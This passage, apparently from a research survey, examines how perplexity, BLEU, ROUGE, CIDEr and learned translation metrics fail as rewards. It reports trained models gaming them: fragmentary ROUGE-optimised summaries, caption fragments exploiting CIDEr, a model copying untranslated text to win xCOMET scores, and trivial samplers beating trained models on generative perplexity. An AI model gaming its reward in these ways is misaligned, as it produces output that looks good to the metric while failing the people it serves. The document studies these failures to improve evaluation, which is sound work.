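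The same weakness affects MAUVE, which compares a set of generated texts with a set of reference texts. It represents each text by the features that a language model computes at the last token. When He and colleagues replaced ten consecutive tokens in every text with random ones, the score with GPT-2 features fell by 1.3% for errors at the start, 6.5% for errors in the middle and 99.4% for errors at the end. With RoBERTa features, it fell by about 90% or more in all three cases. A measure that compares many texts at once can still miss errors early in each text if its features mostly describe the last few words.

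MAUVE did not reliably penalize shuffled sentences when it used RoBERTa features. It did when it used features from ELECTRA, a model trained to detect which tokens in a text have been replaced, and these features also gave the best agreement with human judgements. He et al. suspect that this training made ELECTRA more sensitive to errors.

A model used as a judge may also give higher scores to text from its own family. GPT-2 small scored the output of a fine-tuned copy of itself at −21.1, higher than the −24.4 it gave the output of a fine-tuned GPT-2 large. GPT-2 large and OPT, a bigger model from another developer, both scored the larger generator's output higher. Upadhyay and colleagues used a version of GPT for their fluency reward and GPT-2 to evaluate fluency, so their automatic test shared many of the reward's likely weaknesses. They based their conclusions on human ratings.

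### Do stronger scoring models fix the problem?

Larger scoring models still favor repetitive text. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* used Llama-3.1-8B to score text from models whose internal activations the researchers had altered. The perplexities did not match separate ratings of coherence, and the paper suggests that highly repetitive outputs were the cause. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) used the 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 to score five sample continuations. One made of repetitions and one that was correct but very simple had the lowest perplexities, while a well-formed sentence that used the word "carrot" in an unusual way had the highest. Five examples are too few to show how often this happens, but the pattern is consistent with how perplexity is calculated.

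Tanaka, Akamatsu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment in *Diffusion Language Models as Open Quantum Systems*. The kind of diffusion language model they used starts with a blank text and fills in tokens at many positions over a series of steps. Their remasking method blanks some tokens again so that the model can replace them, and it is more likely to pick tokens that are hard for the model to reconstruct from the rest. They scored generated samples of 1,024 tokens with GPT-2 perplexity and a CoLA classifier. They warn that the classifier cuts off long inputs. The limit for RoBERTa models like this one is 512 tokens, so the CoLA score covers roughly half of each sample.

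They also had another language model, Qwen3-32B, compare each sample with one generated without remasking. The table shows the results for SEDD, one of three diffusion models they tested. The last column shows the change in the share of seven-token sequences that repeat an earlier one in the same 128-token window.

| Remasking | Perplexity | CoLA score | Preferred to no remasking | Change in repetition |
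|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1 | 0.285 | – | – |
| From halfway through | 27.5 | 0.335 | 62.0% | +0.03 points |
| From near the start | 12.2 | 0.336 | 53.3% | +1.41 points |

Starting remasking early gave by far the best perplexity and a CoLA score that was no worse, but the judge preferred starting halfway. In an 8-billion-parameter model, early remasking gave a clearly higher CoLA score (0.563 against 0.487), but repetition rose by 4 points and the judge again preferred the later start. A repeated token is easy to predict from its context, so a rule that removes hard-to-predict tokens tends to leave repetition in place.

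The scores were of some use, since the judge slightly preferred even early remasking to none. But they failed to identify the better of two improved versions, which is necessary for tuning a system or training it with a reward. The judge was a language model, so its preferences do not directly measure what readers would want.

### Loops in current models, and the cost of penalizing them

The preference for loops matters because models still produce them. Chen and Wang measured how often open models loop at their developers' recommended settings. They counted a loop when a stretch of at least four tokens appeared five or more times in a row and the repeats together covered at least 60 tokens. With prompts asking for structured output, such as tables, logs, lists or data files, Qwen3-4B looped in 21% of its answers and Llama-3.1-8B in 16%. With prose prompts, the rates were 0% and 7%. Most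 of the loops in structured output continued until the 3,000-token limit.

Sampling settings can make a loop impossible to leave. Under nucleus sampling with a 90% cut-off, a token with a probability of 0.9 or more is the only candidate, so once every token of a repeated passage reaches that level, the model can only keep repeating it. Plain sampling always leaves some chance of leaving the loop, but at a low temperature the two models still generated text up to the length limit almost as often.

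Reasoning models loop more on harder problems. With greedy decoding, Pipis and colleagues found loops in 51% of a small model's answers to the harder competition problems and 13% of its answers to the easier ones. Larger models loop less, but still often. Among models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the 1.5-billion-parameter version looped in 76% of its answers and the 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. All of these models are open, and the largest commercial systems may behave differently.

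The obvious repair is to combine a fluency score with a penalty for repetition. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) does this with

$$\mathrm{FDR}=\frac{(\mathrm{Dist}_2)^2}{\ln \mathrm{PPL}}$$

where $\mathrm{Dist}_2$ is the share of two-token sequences in a text that are distinct. The square turns out to be essential. If a text consists of $n$ copies of one sentence, $\mathrm{Dist}_2$ is about $1/n$. The logarithm of the perplexity also shrinks to about $1/n$ of its original value, since the later copies are nearly free. Without the square, the two effects would cancel and the loop would score as well as the single sentence. With it, the score falls in proportion to $1/n$.

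Such a term catches only verbatim loops. Pipis and colleagues describe a model that kept deriving the same fact in different words before it began repeating one sentence exactly. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) likewise reports that methods designed for repeated word sequences miss loops of reasoning.

Repetition is also often legitimate. DRY, a widely used sampling rule, penalizes a token more heavily the longer the earlier passage it would copy. Chen and Wang found that it reduced loops but lowered accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points, because derivations constantly reuse the same expressions. A rule that counted how often a passage had recurred, rather than how long the match was, almost eliminated endless loops without that loss. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) reports that a strong repetition penalty changed the standard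 refusal "I cannot help with that" to "I cannot help with thus".

### Fluent text that has lost its meaning

Even when a text has no repetition, a fluency score does not measure whether it conveys the intended meaning. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) tested this with two translation models in a chain. The first translated French image captions into English, and the second translated that English into German. They then trained both together, rewarding the first model according to the probability the second assigned to the correct German caption. The reward did not require the intermediate text to remain English.

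The text that the first model wrote for the second to translate soon stopped being normal English, a change known as language drift. The caption "an old man wearing a black jacket is looking on the table" became a string ending in "table table table". One trained model used "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions where the human version had "child", and the second model learned to translate "punk" as if it meant "child".

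Lee and colleagues then added a fluency term to the reward:

$$R=\log p_B(\text{German}\mid\text{English})+\beta\,\log p_{LM}(\text{English})$$

Here $p_B$ is the second translator, $p_{LM}$ is a fixed language model and $\beta$ sets the weight given to fluency. A further version also rewarded messages that a separate model could match to the captioned image. The table shows results with a language model trained on Wikipedia. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation, so a falling score in the English column means drift.

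| Reward | English (BLEU) | German (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| German caption only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| German caption and fluency | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| German caption, fluency and image | 23.7 | 27.9 |

The fluency term recovered more than half of the lost English score. But the model trained with it alone scored slightly better on fluency than the model trained with the image reward as well, even though its messages matched the human English less closely. For a caption about a football player in red and white talking to a coach, the fluency-trained model wrote "a player of white and red talking to a coach", followed by stray quotation marks. The sentence is nearly normal English but leaves out the football.

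The word counts show the same trade-off. On a separate set of sentences, adding the fluency term raised the share of full stops that the model reproduced from 36% to 84% but lowered the share of adjectives from 32% to 21%. Adding the image reward brought adjectives back to 33%. The fluency-trained model also overused quotation marks, which are common in the text used to train language models but rare in captions.

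A language model trained on image captions reduced drift further, raising BLEU to 25.1, and adding the image reward gained only about one more point. Much of the remaining problem with the Wikipedia model may therefore have been a mismatch in style rather than a loss of meaning. Rewarding fluency word by word made results worse, and Lee and colleagues suspect that the frequent fluency rewards outweighed the single reward for the translation. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) compared the fluency reward with a method that repeatedly trains a copy of the model on the task and then has the original imitate the copy's output. The fluency reward helped, but it left more drift than this method did.

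## What happens when a model is trained to maximise BLEU or ROUGE?

BLEU and ROUGE score a text by how many short word sequences, or n-grams, it shares with a reference text. Researchers designed BLEU for machine translation and ROUGE for summarisation. Both metrics can detect failures that a fluency score misses, such as a fluent sentence on the wrong subject or the answer "I don't know", because these share few words with the reference. When researchers trained models on these metrics, the scores usually rose, but human readers did not always see an improvement. In one experiment, readers found the text much harder to read after the model was trained this way.

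### How the metrics count overlap

BLEU is based on precision, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. A plain count would give full marks to "the the the" whenever the reference contains "the". BLEU therefore clips the count, so that an n-gram earns credit only as many times as it occurs in the reference. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, give the full formula:

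$$\mathrm{BLEU}=\mathrm{BP}\cdot\exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{N}w_n\log p_n\Big),\qquad \mathrm{BP}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c>r\\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c\le r\end{cases}$$

Here $p_n$ is the clipped precision for sequences of $n$ words, $w_n$ is its weight (usually $1/N$), and $N$ is the longest sequence length counted, usually 4. The brevity penalty BP lowers the score when the candidate's length $c$ is less than the reference's length $r$. Without it, a generator could score well by writing only a few words that are likely to appear in the reference.

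Suppose the reference is "the bank sued the mayor after the election". The table gives BLEU scores for three candidates with $N=2$. The brevity penalty is 1 for all three, so BLEU is the square root of the product of the unigram and bigram precisions.

| Candidate | Single words | Word pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| the bank sued the mayor after the vote | 7/8 | 6/7 | 0.87 |
| the mayor sued the bank after the vote | 7/8 | 4/7 | 0.71 |
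| following the election the mayor faced a lawsuit from the bank | 6/11 | 3/10 | 0.40 |

Swapping "the bank" and "the mayor" reverses who sued whom but keeps 82% of the score. The accurate rewording gets less than half the score of the first candidate because BLEU compares words, not meanings. Extra references help because a match with any of them counts, but they cannot cover every good way to write a sentence.

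With the usual $N=4$, the swap would lower BLEU much more, because no three-word sequence survives it. Reordering the sentences of a longer text lowers the score only slightly. If a 100-word text of five equal sentences matches its reference exactly, shuffling the sentences breaks at most four of the joins between them. Each broken join removes one matching word pair, two matching three-word sequences and three matching four-word sequences. BLEU falls from 1 to about 0.94, even if the argument no longer makes sense.

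BLEU is a sequence-level reward, but it mostly measures local word matches. Only the length and the clipped counts depend on the text as a whole. Clipping makes BLEU better than a fluency score at catching repetition, because extra copies of a sentence get no credit once they outnumber those in the reference.

ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 measure recall, the share of the reference's single words or word pairs that the candidate contains. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. It compares word order across the whole text, but the reversed sentence still matches five of the reference's eight words ("the", "sued", "the", "after", "the"), compared with seven for the first candidate.

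### What training on the metrics did

Ranzato and colleagues trained models on BLEU and ROUGE-2 with a method called MIXER. It starts with next-token training, then applies the policy gradient to the last two or three tokens of each text while continuing next-token training on the rest. It extends the policy gradient backwards, a few tokens at a time, until it covers the whole text. With greedy decoding, ROUGE-2 on news headlines rose from 13.0 to 16.2, BLEU on German-to-English translation from 17.7 to 20.7, and BLEU on image captions from 27.8 to 29.2.

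The gains did not carry over fully from one metric to another. The headline-generation model trained on ROUGE-2 scored 5.8 on BLEU, compared with 8.2 for a model trained only on next-token prediction and 9.3 for one trained on BLEU. For an article warning that Greece risked bankruptcy if it did not take radical measures, MIXER's headline began "greece does not take radical measures". This overlaps well with the article's wording but leaves out the "if".

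*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) compared a gain in BLEU with human ratings. BLEU works best on a large collection of sentences, so the team used a single-sentence variant they called GLEU. It pools all sequences of one to four words and takes the lower of precision and recall. The three candidates above score 0.85, 0.42 and 0.24 on GLEU, so the reversed sentence still scores higher than the accurate rewording. To keep training stable, the team combined the GLEU reward with the next-token objective.

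On English-to-French translation, reinforcement learning raised the BLEU score of a combination of eight models from 40.35 to 41.16. The average human rating of 500 sentences, on a scale from 0 to 6, went from 4.46 to 4.44. Human translations averaged 4.82. On English-to-German, the average single model improved by about 0.4 BLEU on the development data but got slightly worse on the test data. The team noted that 500 sentences might be too few to detect the effect of such a small BLEU gain, but they also suspected a mismatch between BLEU and translation quality. They left reinforcement learning out of their experiments on Google's production data.

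Tuning the beam search gave some of the same BLEU gain without reinforcement learning. On the French development data, reinforcement learning added 1.7 points with a basic beam search, but only 0.8 once the team had tuned the search to avoid translations that were too short or skipped part of the source.

In *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016) simplified the training method. For each image, the model generates one caption by random sampling and another by greedy decoding. The greedy caption's score is the baseline $b$ in the policy gradient, so a sampled caption becomes more probable only if it scores higher than the one the model would normally produce. They trained models on four overlap metrics, including CIDEr, which gives more weight to rarer word sequences, and METEOR, which also counts synonyms and related word forms as matches.

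| Score on | Next-token prediction only | CIDEr reward | BLEU reward | ROUGE-L reward | METEOR reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 90.9 | 106.3 | 94.4 | 97.7 | 80.5 |
| BLEU | 28.6 | 31.9 | 33.2 | 31.6 | 25.3 |
| ROUGE-L | 52.3 | 54.3 | 53.9 | 55.4 | 51.3 |
| METEOR | 24.1 | 25.5 | 24.6 | 24.5 | 25.9 |

Each metric rose most when it was the reward. Training on CIDEr also improved the other three metrics, whereas training on METEOR lowered the other three. When the CIDEr calculation left out the marker that ends a caption, most of the gains came from fragments such as "with a" and "and a", even though this version of CIDEr had safeguards against gaming. Counting the end marker as a word fixed the problem, because an unfinished caption then missed the matches at the end.

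The damage was clearest in summaries of news articles. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017) used the self-critical method with ROUGE-L as the reward, either alone or in a weighted sum with the next-token loss. For each model, five people rated each of 100 summaries from 1 to 10.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
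| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both combined | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the best ROUGE scores wrote the least readable and least relevant summaries. Its summary of a motor-racing article contained "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." and ended in stray full stops and the words "In" and "And". That summary scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, against 41.6 for the one from the model trained only on next-token prediction. The fragments probably arise because ROUGE-L allows gaps between matching words, so a lone "in" can extend the match without belonging to a sentence. Using ROUGE-2 as the reward was no better, as the summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) left the ROUGE-only model out of its comparison because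 of its poor readability.

### Did the models learn from the reward?

Training on a metric can also raise scores by making a model more certain of what it already preferred. In one of Rennie and colleagues' examples, a photograph shows a blue boat beside a building. After next-token training, their models' top caption was "a blue of a building with a blue umbrella on it". After CIDEr training, it was "a blue boat is sitting on the side of a building". The second caption is better, but the typical probability of each word in the top caption also rose, from about 0.29 to 0.82.

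Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, tested how much the reward contributed to the gains from reinforcement learning. Training a German-to-English model with BLEU as the reward raised its BLEU score from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output, regardless of quality, the score rose to 30.72.

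The likely cause is called the peakiness effect. With a constant reward and no baseline, every update makes the sampled token more probable. The model mostly samples tokens it already favours, so those tokens tend to become even more probable. Rare tokens get a larger push when sampled, which makes the average update zero, but a typical training run seldom samples them. This sharpening can raise BLEU in the same way as lowering the temperature.

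Choshen and colleagues also simulated the choice of a single token from a vocabulary of about 30,000. The best token earned a reward of 2, the ten tokens that the model initially favoured earned 1, and all others earned 0. Within 100,000 updates, the best token became the most probable only if it had started in second place. In the real translation model, the correct token was fourth or lower in about half of the cases where it was not already first, so reinforcement learning would rarely correct those errors.

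Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, found that the reward matters when the model has something new to learn. Reinforcement learning added little on the kind of text their model had already trained on, whatever the reward. They then adapted a model trained on other data to TED talks, using BLEU as the reward.

| Training on TED talks | BLEU |
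|---|---|
| None | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward, no baseline | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward, average-reward baseline | 24.53 |
| BLEU reward, comparing five samples | 27.08 |
| Ordinary training on the reference translations | 29.38 |

In Kiegeland and Kreutzer's experiments, the constant reward brought no improvement, and the BLEU reward helped most when training compared several samples. GRPO also compares samples, so a constant reward would give it nothing to learn from and could not produce the sharpening that Choshen and colleagues describe. Kiegeland and Kreutzer measured success in BLEU, so their results show that models can learn to increase the reward, but not that readers would prefer the translations.

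### The case for overlap rewards

Combining an overlap reward with next-token training avoided the worst damage. In the summarisation experiments, it also kept 55% of the ROUGE-1 improvement on CNN and Daily Mail articles and 94% on New York Times articles. Next-token training discourages fragments because they are improbable in human summaries, but it does not guarantee accuracy. The combined model's summary of the motor-racing article falsely stated that "Button was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain".

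Chang and colleagues make a stronger case for BLEU with newer models. Using nearly 900 pairs of chatbot answers that users had compared, they checked how often BLEU scored the preferred answer higher. With five model-written references per prompt, it did so 74.2% of the time, only a few percentage points below two strong reward models, which are networks trained to predict human preferences. Always choosing the longer answer matched users' preferences 65.1% of the time. BLEU needed good references, though, and matched users' preferences only 60.9% of the time with a single reference from a very small model.

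They then trained with GRPO on 5,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, using BLEU as the reward. The table gives average scores on four benchmarks judged by a language model.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 29.1 |
| Next-token training on the references | 40.0 | 33.2 |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 31.6 |

A random reward left the Qwen model at 35.3, so sharpening alone does not explain the gain. Two of the researchers compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote each answer. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases, and the other in 52.5%.

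Chang and colleagues say they avoided the failures of earlier work by using stronger starting models, better references and better training algorithms. The short training run may also have helped, since one pass through 5,000 prompts gives a model little time to learn to exploit flaws in the metric. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that BLEU works less well for mathematics and multilingual tasks, because the wording of correct answers varies so much.

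Overlap metrics also remain useful for comparing similar systems that were not trained on them. Two versions of a translation system tend to lose about the same number of points for valid rewordings, so much of that error cancels out. In Google's tests, the neural system scored higher than the older phrase-based one on both BLEU (40.35 against 37.0) and human ratings (4.46 against 3.87). The two measures diverged only for the version trained on a metric similar to BLEU.

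### Learned metrics have loopholes too

Most developers have replaced overlap rewards with programs that check answers, where the task allows it, and with learned scores elsewhere. For general chatbots, the score usually comes from a reward model or a language model acting as a judge. In *ColdGANs*, Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2020) rejected BLEU and ROUGE because these scores agree poorly with human judgement, and used a discriminator instead. Other researchers have compared discriminators with n-gram rewards in grammar correction.

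In translation, the new rewards are neural networks, such as COMETKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX, trained to predict human quality ratings. *RIVAL* (2025) describes systems that combine such metrics with fixed rules, and one that uses xCOMET to reward individual tokens according to how serious their errors are. These metrics do much the same job as reward models. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) tested COMETKiwi, a small network from 2022, on choosing the better of two translations. COMETKiwi was about as accurate as the best reward models on German and more accurate on Chinese.

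A learned metric can give a good rewording a high score, but a model trained on that metric can still exploit its mistakes. *TAPO* (2026) trained small models to translate mathematics problems into English before solving them, with rewards for both the translation and the answer. The translation reward came from a learned metric (xCOMET or COMETKiwi) or from ChrF++, which measures overlap in sequences of characters and words. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which supplied none of the rewards, then graded the translations from 0 to 100.

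| Translation reward | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.4 | 66.0 |
| None, only correct answers | 70.1 | 72.0 |
| xCOMET | 61.0 | 77.8 |
| COMETKiwi | 73.9 | 77.3 |
| ChrF++ | 74.6 | 78.8 |

With xCOMET as the reward, Qwen learned to copy the original problem instead of translating it, because xCOMET often gave the copy a high score. Its grades fell for German, French, Spanish (from 87 to 52) and Swahili (from 8 to 0), the four test languages written in the Latin alphabet. Of these, only Swahili was in Qwen's training data, so the copying seems to have spread from Swahili to the other three. Copying is much less likely to score well on ChrF++, because a copied Swahili problem shares few character sequences with an English reference. Llama improved under all three metrics, so not every model learns to exploit a flaw in its reward.

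*Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes more such failures in metrics that work without a reference. MetricX scores run from −25 to 0, where 0 is best. For an English sentence that needed translating into Chinese, a Korean translation scored −2.36, an English paraphrase scored −3.08, and a Chinese translation with an invented extra clause scored −2.05. Training on such scores made the errors more common in some languages, to the point where models repeated the source. Models trained against a frozen model judge can exploit its errors in the same way.

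Liu and colleagues added checks for the known failures. A language detector gives any output in the wrong language the minimum score of −25. A word-alignment score matches words in the source to words of similar meaning in the translation, and falls if the translation omits or adds material. A word copied from the source matches itself perfectly, which can teach a model to mix languages, so they remove passages in the wrong language before calculating alignment. Gemini 3 Flash scored the translations, and with these checks an 8-billion-parameter model improved from 57.3 to 67.0 out of 100 across more than 1,400 language pairs.

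## Why can no fixed score on single texts detect collapse?

Suppose a reward model gave every text the score that a careful reader would give it. A generator could still earn the highest possible average by writing one top-scoring text over and over, because the average doesn't depend on whether the texts differ. A better scorer would not help, since the problem comes from scoring texts one at a time and averaging the results.

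### Why repeating the best text is optimal

Let $G(x)$ be the probability that the generator writes text $x$, and let $s(x)$ be any fixed per-output score. The average score is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim G}[s(x)]=\sum_x G(x)\,s(x)\;\le\;\max_x s(x)$$

A generator's average score weights each text's score by the probability of writing that text. This average cannot exceed the highest score of any single text, so a generator that always writes one top-scoring text gets the highest possible average. The average is also linear in the generator's probabilities. Moving one percentage point of probability from a text that scores 0.6 to one that scores 0.9 always adds 0.003, even if the generator already writes the second text most of the time, because every copy of a text gets the same score.

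Tiny differences in score are enough to favour collapse. Suppose a generator can write 100 good poems in response to a request. One scores 0.91 and the other 99 score 0.90. A generator that writes each equally often averages 0.9001, while one that always writes the top poem averages 0.91. If all 100 scored exactly 0.90, both generators would have the same average, so the score could not distinguish them.

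With many prompts, the argument applies to each one separately, so it is optimal to give one fixed reply for each prompt. This is harmless for a mathematics problem with one right answer, but it matters when people ask for story ideas or shop names.

Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, point out that the argument applies to any judge of single texts. It also applies to win rates against a fixed set of opponents, since a text's chance of winning is itself a fixed score. It does not apply to a discriminator retrained on the generator's outputs, because the discriminator's scores change as the generator changes.

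### Two scores allow two texts

Researchers often report a second score as a safeguard. A common choice is word entropy, also called unigram or token entropy, which measures how evenly a text spreads its tokens over different words:

$$H_{\text{word}}(x)=-\sum_{w}\hat p_x(w)\,\log \hat p_x(w)$$

Here $\hat p_x(w)$ is the share of the tokens in text $x$ that are $w$. A text that consists of one repeated word has an entropy of 0, and long web pages typically score between 5 and 6. Researchers calculate the entropy of each sample and then average the results, so entropy is another per-output score.

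Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported*, proved that a second score adds little. Their Proposition 1 applies to any two per-output scores on a finite set of texts, such as all texts up to a given length. For each of the best trade-offs, where neither average score can improve without the other getting worse, some generator achieves it by writing at most two distinct texts.

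The proof plots each text as a point, with one score on each axis. A generator's pair of averages is a weighted average of these points, so it lies in the smallest convex polygon that contains them all. A generator inside the polygon can always improve both scores, so the best trade-offs lie on the boundary. Every boundary point is on an edge, and a generator can reach it by mixing the two texts at the ends of that edge in the right proportion.

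For example, suppose a benchmark asks for the most fluent output with an average word entropy of at least 5.

| Text | Fluency | Word entropy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 5 |

Always writing C meets the requirement with a fluency of 6. Alternating between A and B also gives an average entropy of 5, but with an average fluency of 7. Adding thousands of other texts would change the answer only if some of them lay outside the polygon, and the new optimum would still need at most two texts. By the same reasoning, $k$ scores require at most $k$ distinct texts, so each added score raises the limit by only one.

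### What generative perplexity measures

This problem has become pressing in research on diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at once over a series of steps. Such a model can reach the same text by an enormous number of routes, so researchers usually cannot calculate the exact probability it gives to a real text. Instead, they measure the perplexity of the model's own texts under a fixed scoring model, usually GPT-2 large, and call the result generative perplexity. For example, *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (Zekri, Uscidda and colleagues, 2026) compares its models with earlier ones by plotting generative perplexity against word entropy.

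Franca and Tong show what the measure rewards by splitting it in two. Let $R(x)$ be the probability that the scoring model gives to text $x$. For any text that the generator can write,

$$-\log R(x)=-\log G(x)+\log\frac{G(x)}{R(x)}$$

Averaging both sides over the generator's own texts gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim G}[-\log R(x)]=H(G)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,R)$$

Dividing the left side by the number of tokens and taking the exponential gives generative perplexity. $H(G)$ is the generator's entropy over whole texts, which is high if the generator writes many different ones. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,R)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the generator's probabilities are from the scoring model's. A generator can therefore lower its perplexity by becoming more like the scoring model or by becoming less varied. Ordinary perplexity on real text splits in a similar way, but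 its entropy term is that of the real text, so it is the same for every model.

Suppose the scoring model gives three sentences probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Generator's probabilities | Entropy | Divergence | Total (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.03 | 0 | 1.03 |
| 0.75, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

A nat is the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms. The total improves at every step from the first row, where the generator copies the scoring model perfectly, to the last, where it always writes the first sentence.

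The divergence term does little to prevent collapse because it averages only over texts that the generator writes. If a generator never writes texts that make up half of the scoring model's probability, but keeps the rest in the same proportions, its divergence is $\ln 2=0.69$ nats for a whole text. Over 1,024 tokens, that is less than 0.001 nats per token.

Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Generative Frontiers*, derived the same split a few months earlier and used it to explain why rankings of diffusion models are unstable. They produced entirely different rankings on generative perplexity by slightly changing the temperatures of three models, while all word entropies stayed between 5.07 and 5.89. If a generator's entropy falls by 0.3 nats per token and its divergence stays the same, its perplexity falls by 26%. They recommend testing each model at many temperatures and comparing perplexities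 at equal word entropy.

That is fairer than comparing single settings, but it assumes that a generator with higher word entropy also has higher entropy over whole texts. A generator that always writes the same text breaks this assumption if the text has a wide vocabulary. Measuring $H(G)$ directly isn't feasible, because with 1,024 samples that all differ, the simplest estimate is $\ln 1{,}024=6.93$ nats whether the generator can write millions of texts or trillions.

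### Word lists that score like trained models

To test how easily a generator can get good scores, Franca and Tong built four samplers that need no training and never consult the scoring model:

- Periodic-400 lists the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency and repeats the list until it reaches the length limit.
- Mirror-5000 draws random tokens from the 5,000 most common for the first half of the text, then copies them for the second half.
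- Phrase bank strings together random picks from the 5,000 most common five-token phrases.
- Top-64 draws every token independently from the 64 most common.

They generated 1,024 texts with each sampler and compared them with trained models on web text. In the table below, Self-BLEU is the average n-gram overlap between a generator's own texts, where 1 means they are identical. MAUVE runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the closest match to the reference texts. Plaid and MDLM are diffusion models.

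| Source | Generative perplexity | Word entropy | Self-BLEU | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real web text | 17.1 | 5.48 | 0.050 | 1.000 |
| Plaid | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.051 | 0.896 |
| MDLM | 110.5 | 5.64 | 0.044 | 0.827 |
| Periodic-400 | 19.6 | 5.93 | 1.000 | 0.004 |
| Mirror-5000 | 40.8 | 5.20 | 0.053 | 0.006 |
| Phrase bank | 60.7 | 4.63 | 0.276 | 0.010 |
| Top-64 | 99.9 | 3.78 | 0.144 | 0.004 |

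Periodic-400 has a better perplexity than Plaid and the highest word entropy in the table, yet all its texts repeat the same list, which begins with a comma, "the", a full stop and "to". The list fits into 1,024 tokens about two and a half times, so the scoring model can predict most of the text after the first pass. Lists of other lengths had perplexities between 4.7 and 7.1, well below that of real text, and word entropies in the same range as the trained models'. In a benchmark of news text, a list of 64 tokens had a perplexity of 29.4, compared with 56.9 for real news and 72.1 for the best trained model.

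Mirror-5000 benefits from repetition too. If its random first half had a perplexity of about 1,660 and the scoring model predicted the copy perfectly, the whole text would have a perplexity of 40.8. Franca and Tong tried adjusting perplexity for how much the token at each position varies from one sample to the next. This removed the advantage of Periodic-400, which has no such variation. But Mirror-5000 scored better than every trained diffusion model after the correction, because copying lowers perplexity without reducing the variation at any position.

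These samplers benefit from both a flawed score and the lack of comparison between texts, and a better judge fixes only the first problem. Franca and Tong had four language models choose the better text in thousands of pairs. Three of these judges rated all four samplers below every trained model. The fourth, MiniMax-M3, declared a tie in 93% of comparisons. Incoherence is visible in a single text, so a competent judge can penalise it.

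A score on single texts cannot detect sameness across texts. The diffusion model CoBit-M had a Self-BLEU of 0.545, against 0.047 for a conventional model that writes one token at a time. A higher Self-BLEU means that a model's texts overlap more with each other. Nemotron-3-Ultra, the judge that picked a winner most often, still rated CoBit-M slightly higher than the conventional model (1,691 against 1,681 on a chess-style rating scale). CoBit-M came last of the twelve trained models on the average of six distribution-level measures.

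### Judging texts in groups

The linearity argument does not apply to a score that depends on several texts together. The simplest such score is the chance that two samples differ, $1-\sum_x G(x)^2$. In the three-sentence example, it is 0.62 for the faithful generator and 0 for the one that always writes the first sentence. Because the probabilities are squared, making a text more frequent lowers the score more when that text is already common.

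Amin and colleagues built this kind of comparison into GroupEval, which uses a language model to judge eight texts from one generator at a time. The judge, by default the open model gpt-oss-120b, isn't given the generator's identity or the texts' scores on other measures. It first marks empty or garbled texts as invalid, then gives each valid text 0, 1 or 2 points each for readability, coherence, substance and freedom from degeneration. GroupEval averages the results, counting invalid texts as zero, and rescales the average to a quality score out of 10.

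The judge also sorts the valid texts into "modes", which differ in topic, purpose, genre or structure. Paraphrases share a mode, as do copies of a template with different names filled in. The diversity score is

$$\mathrm{GED}=10\cdot\frac{V}{n}\cdot\frac{-\sum_k p_k\log p_k}{\log n}$$

where $n$ is the number of texts in the group, $V$ is the number of valid ones, and $p_k$ is the share of valid texts in mode $k$. The final score averages this over groups. With letters for modes and × for invalid texts, groups of eight score as follows:

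| Group | Diversity |
|---|---|
| AAAAAAAA | 0 |
| AAAAAAAB | 1.81 |
| AAAABBBB | 3.33 |
| ABCD×××× | 3.33 |
| ABCDEFGH | 10 |

Proposition 1 shows that two distinct texts are enough for any pair of per-output scores. A generator that writes only two distinct texts cannot score above 3.33.

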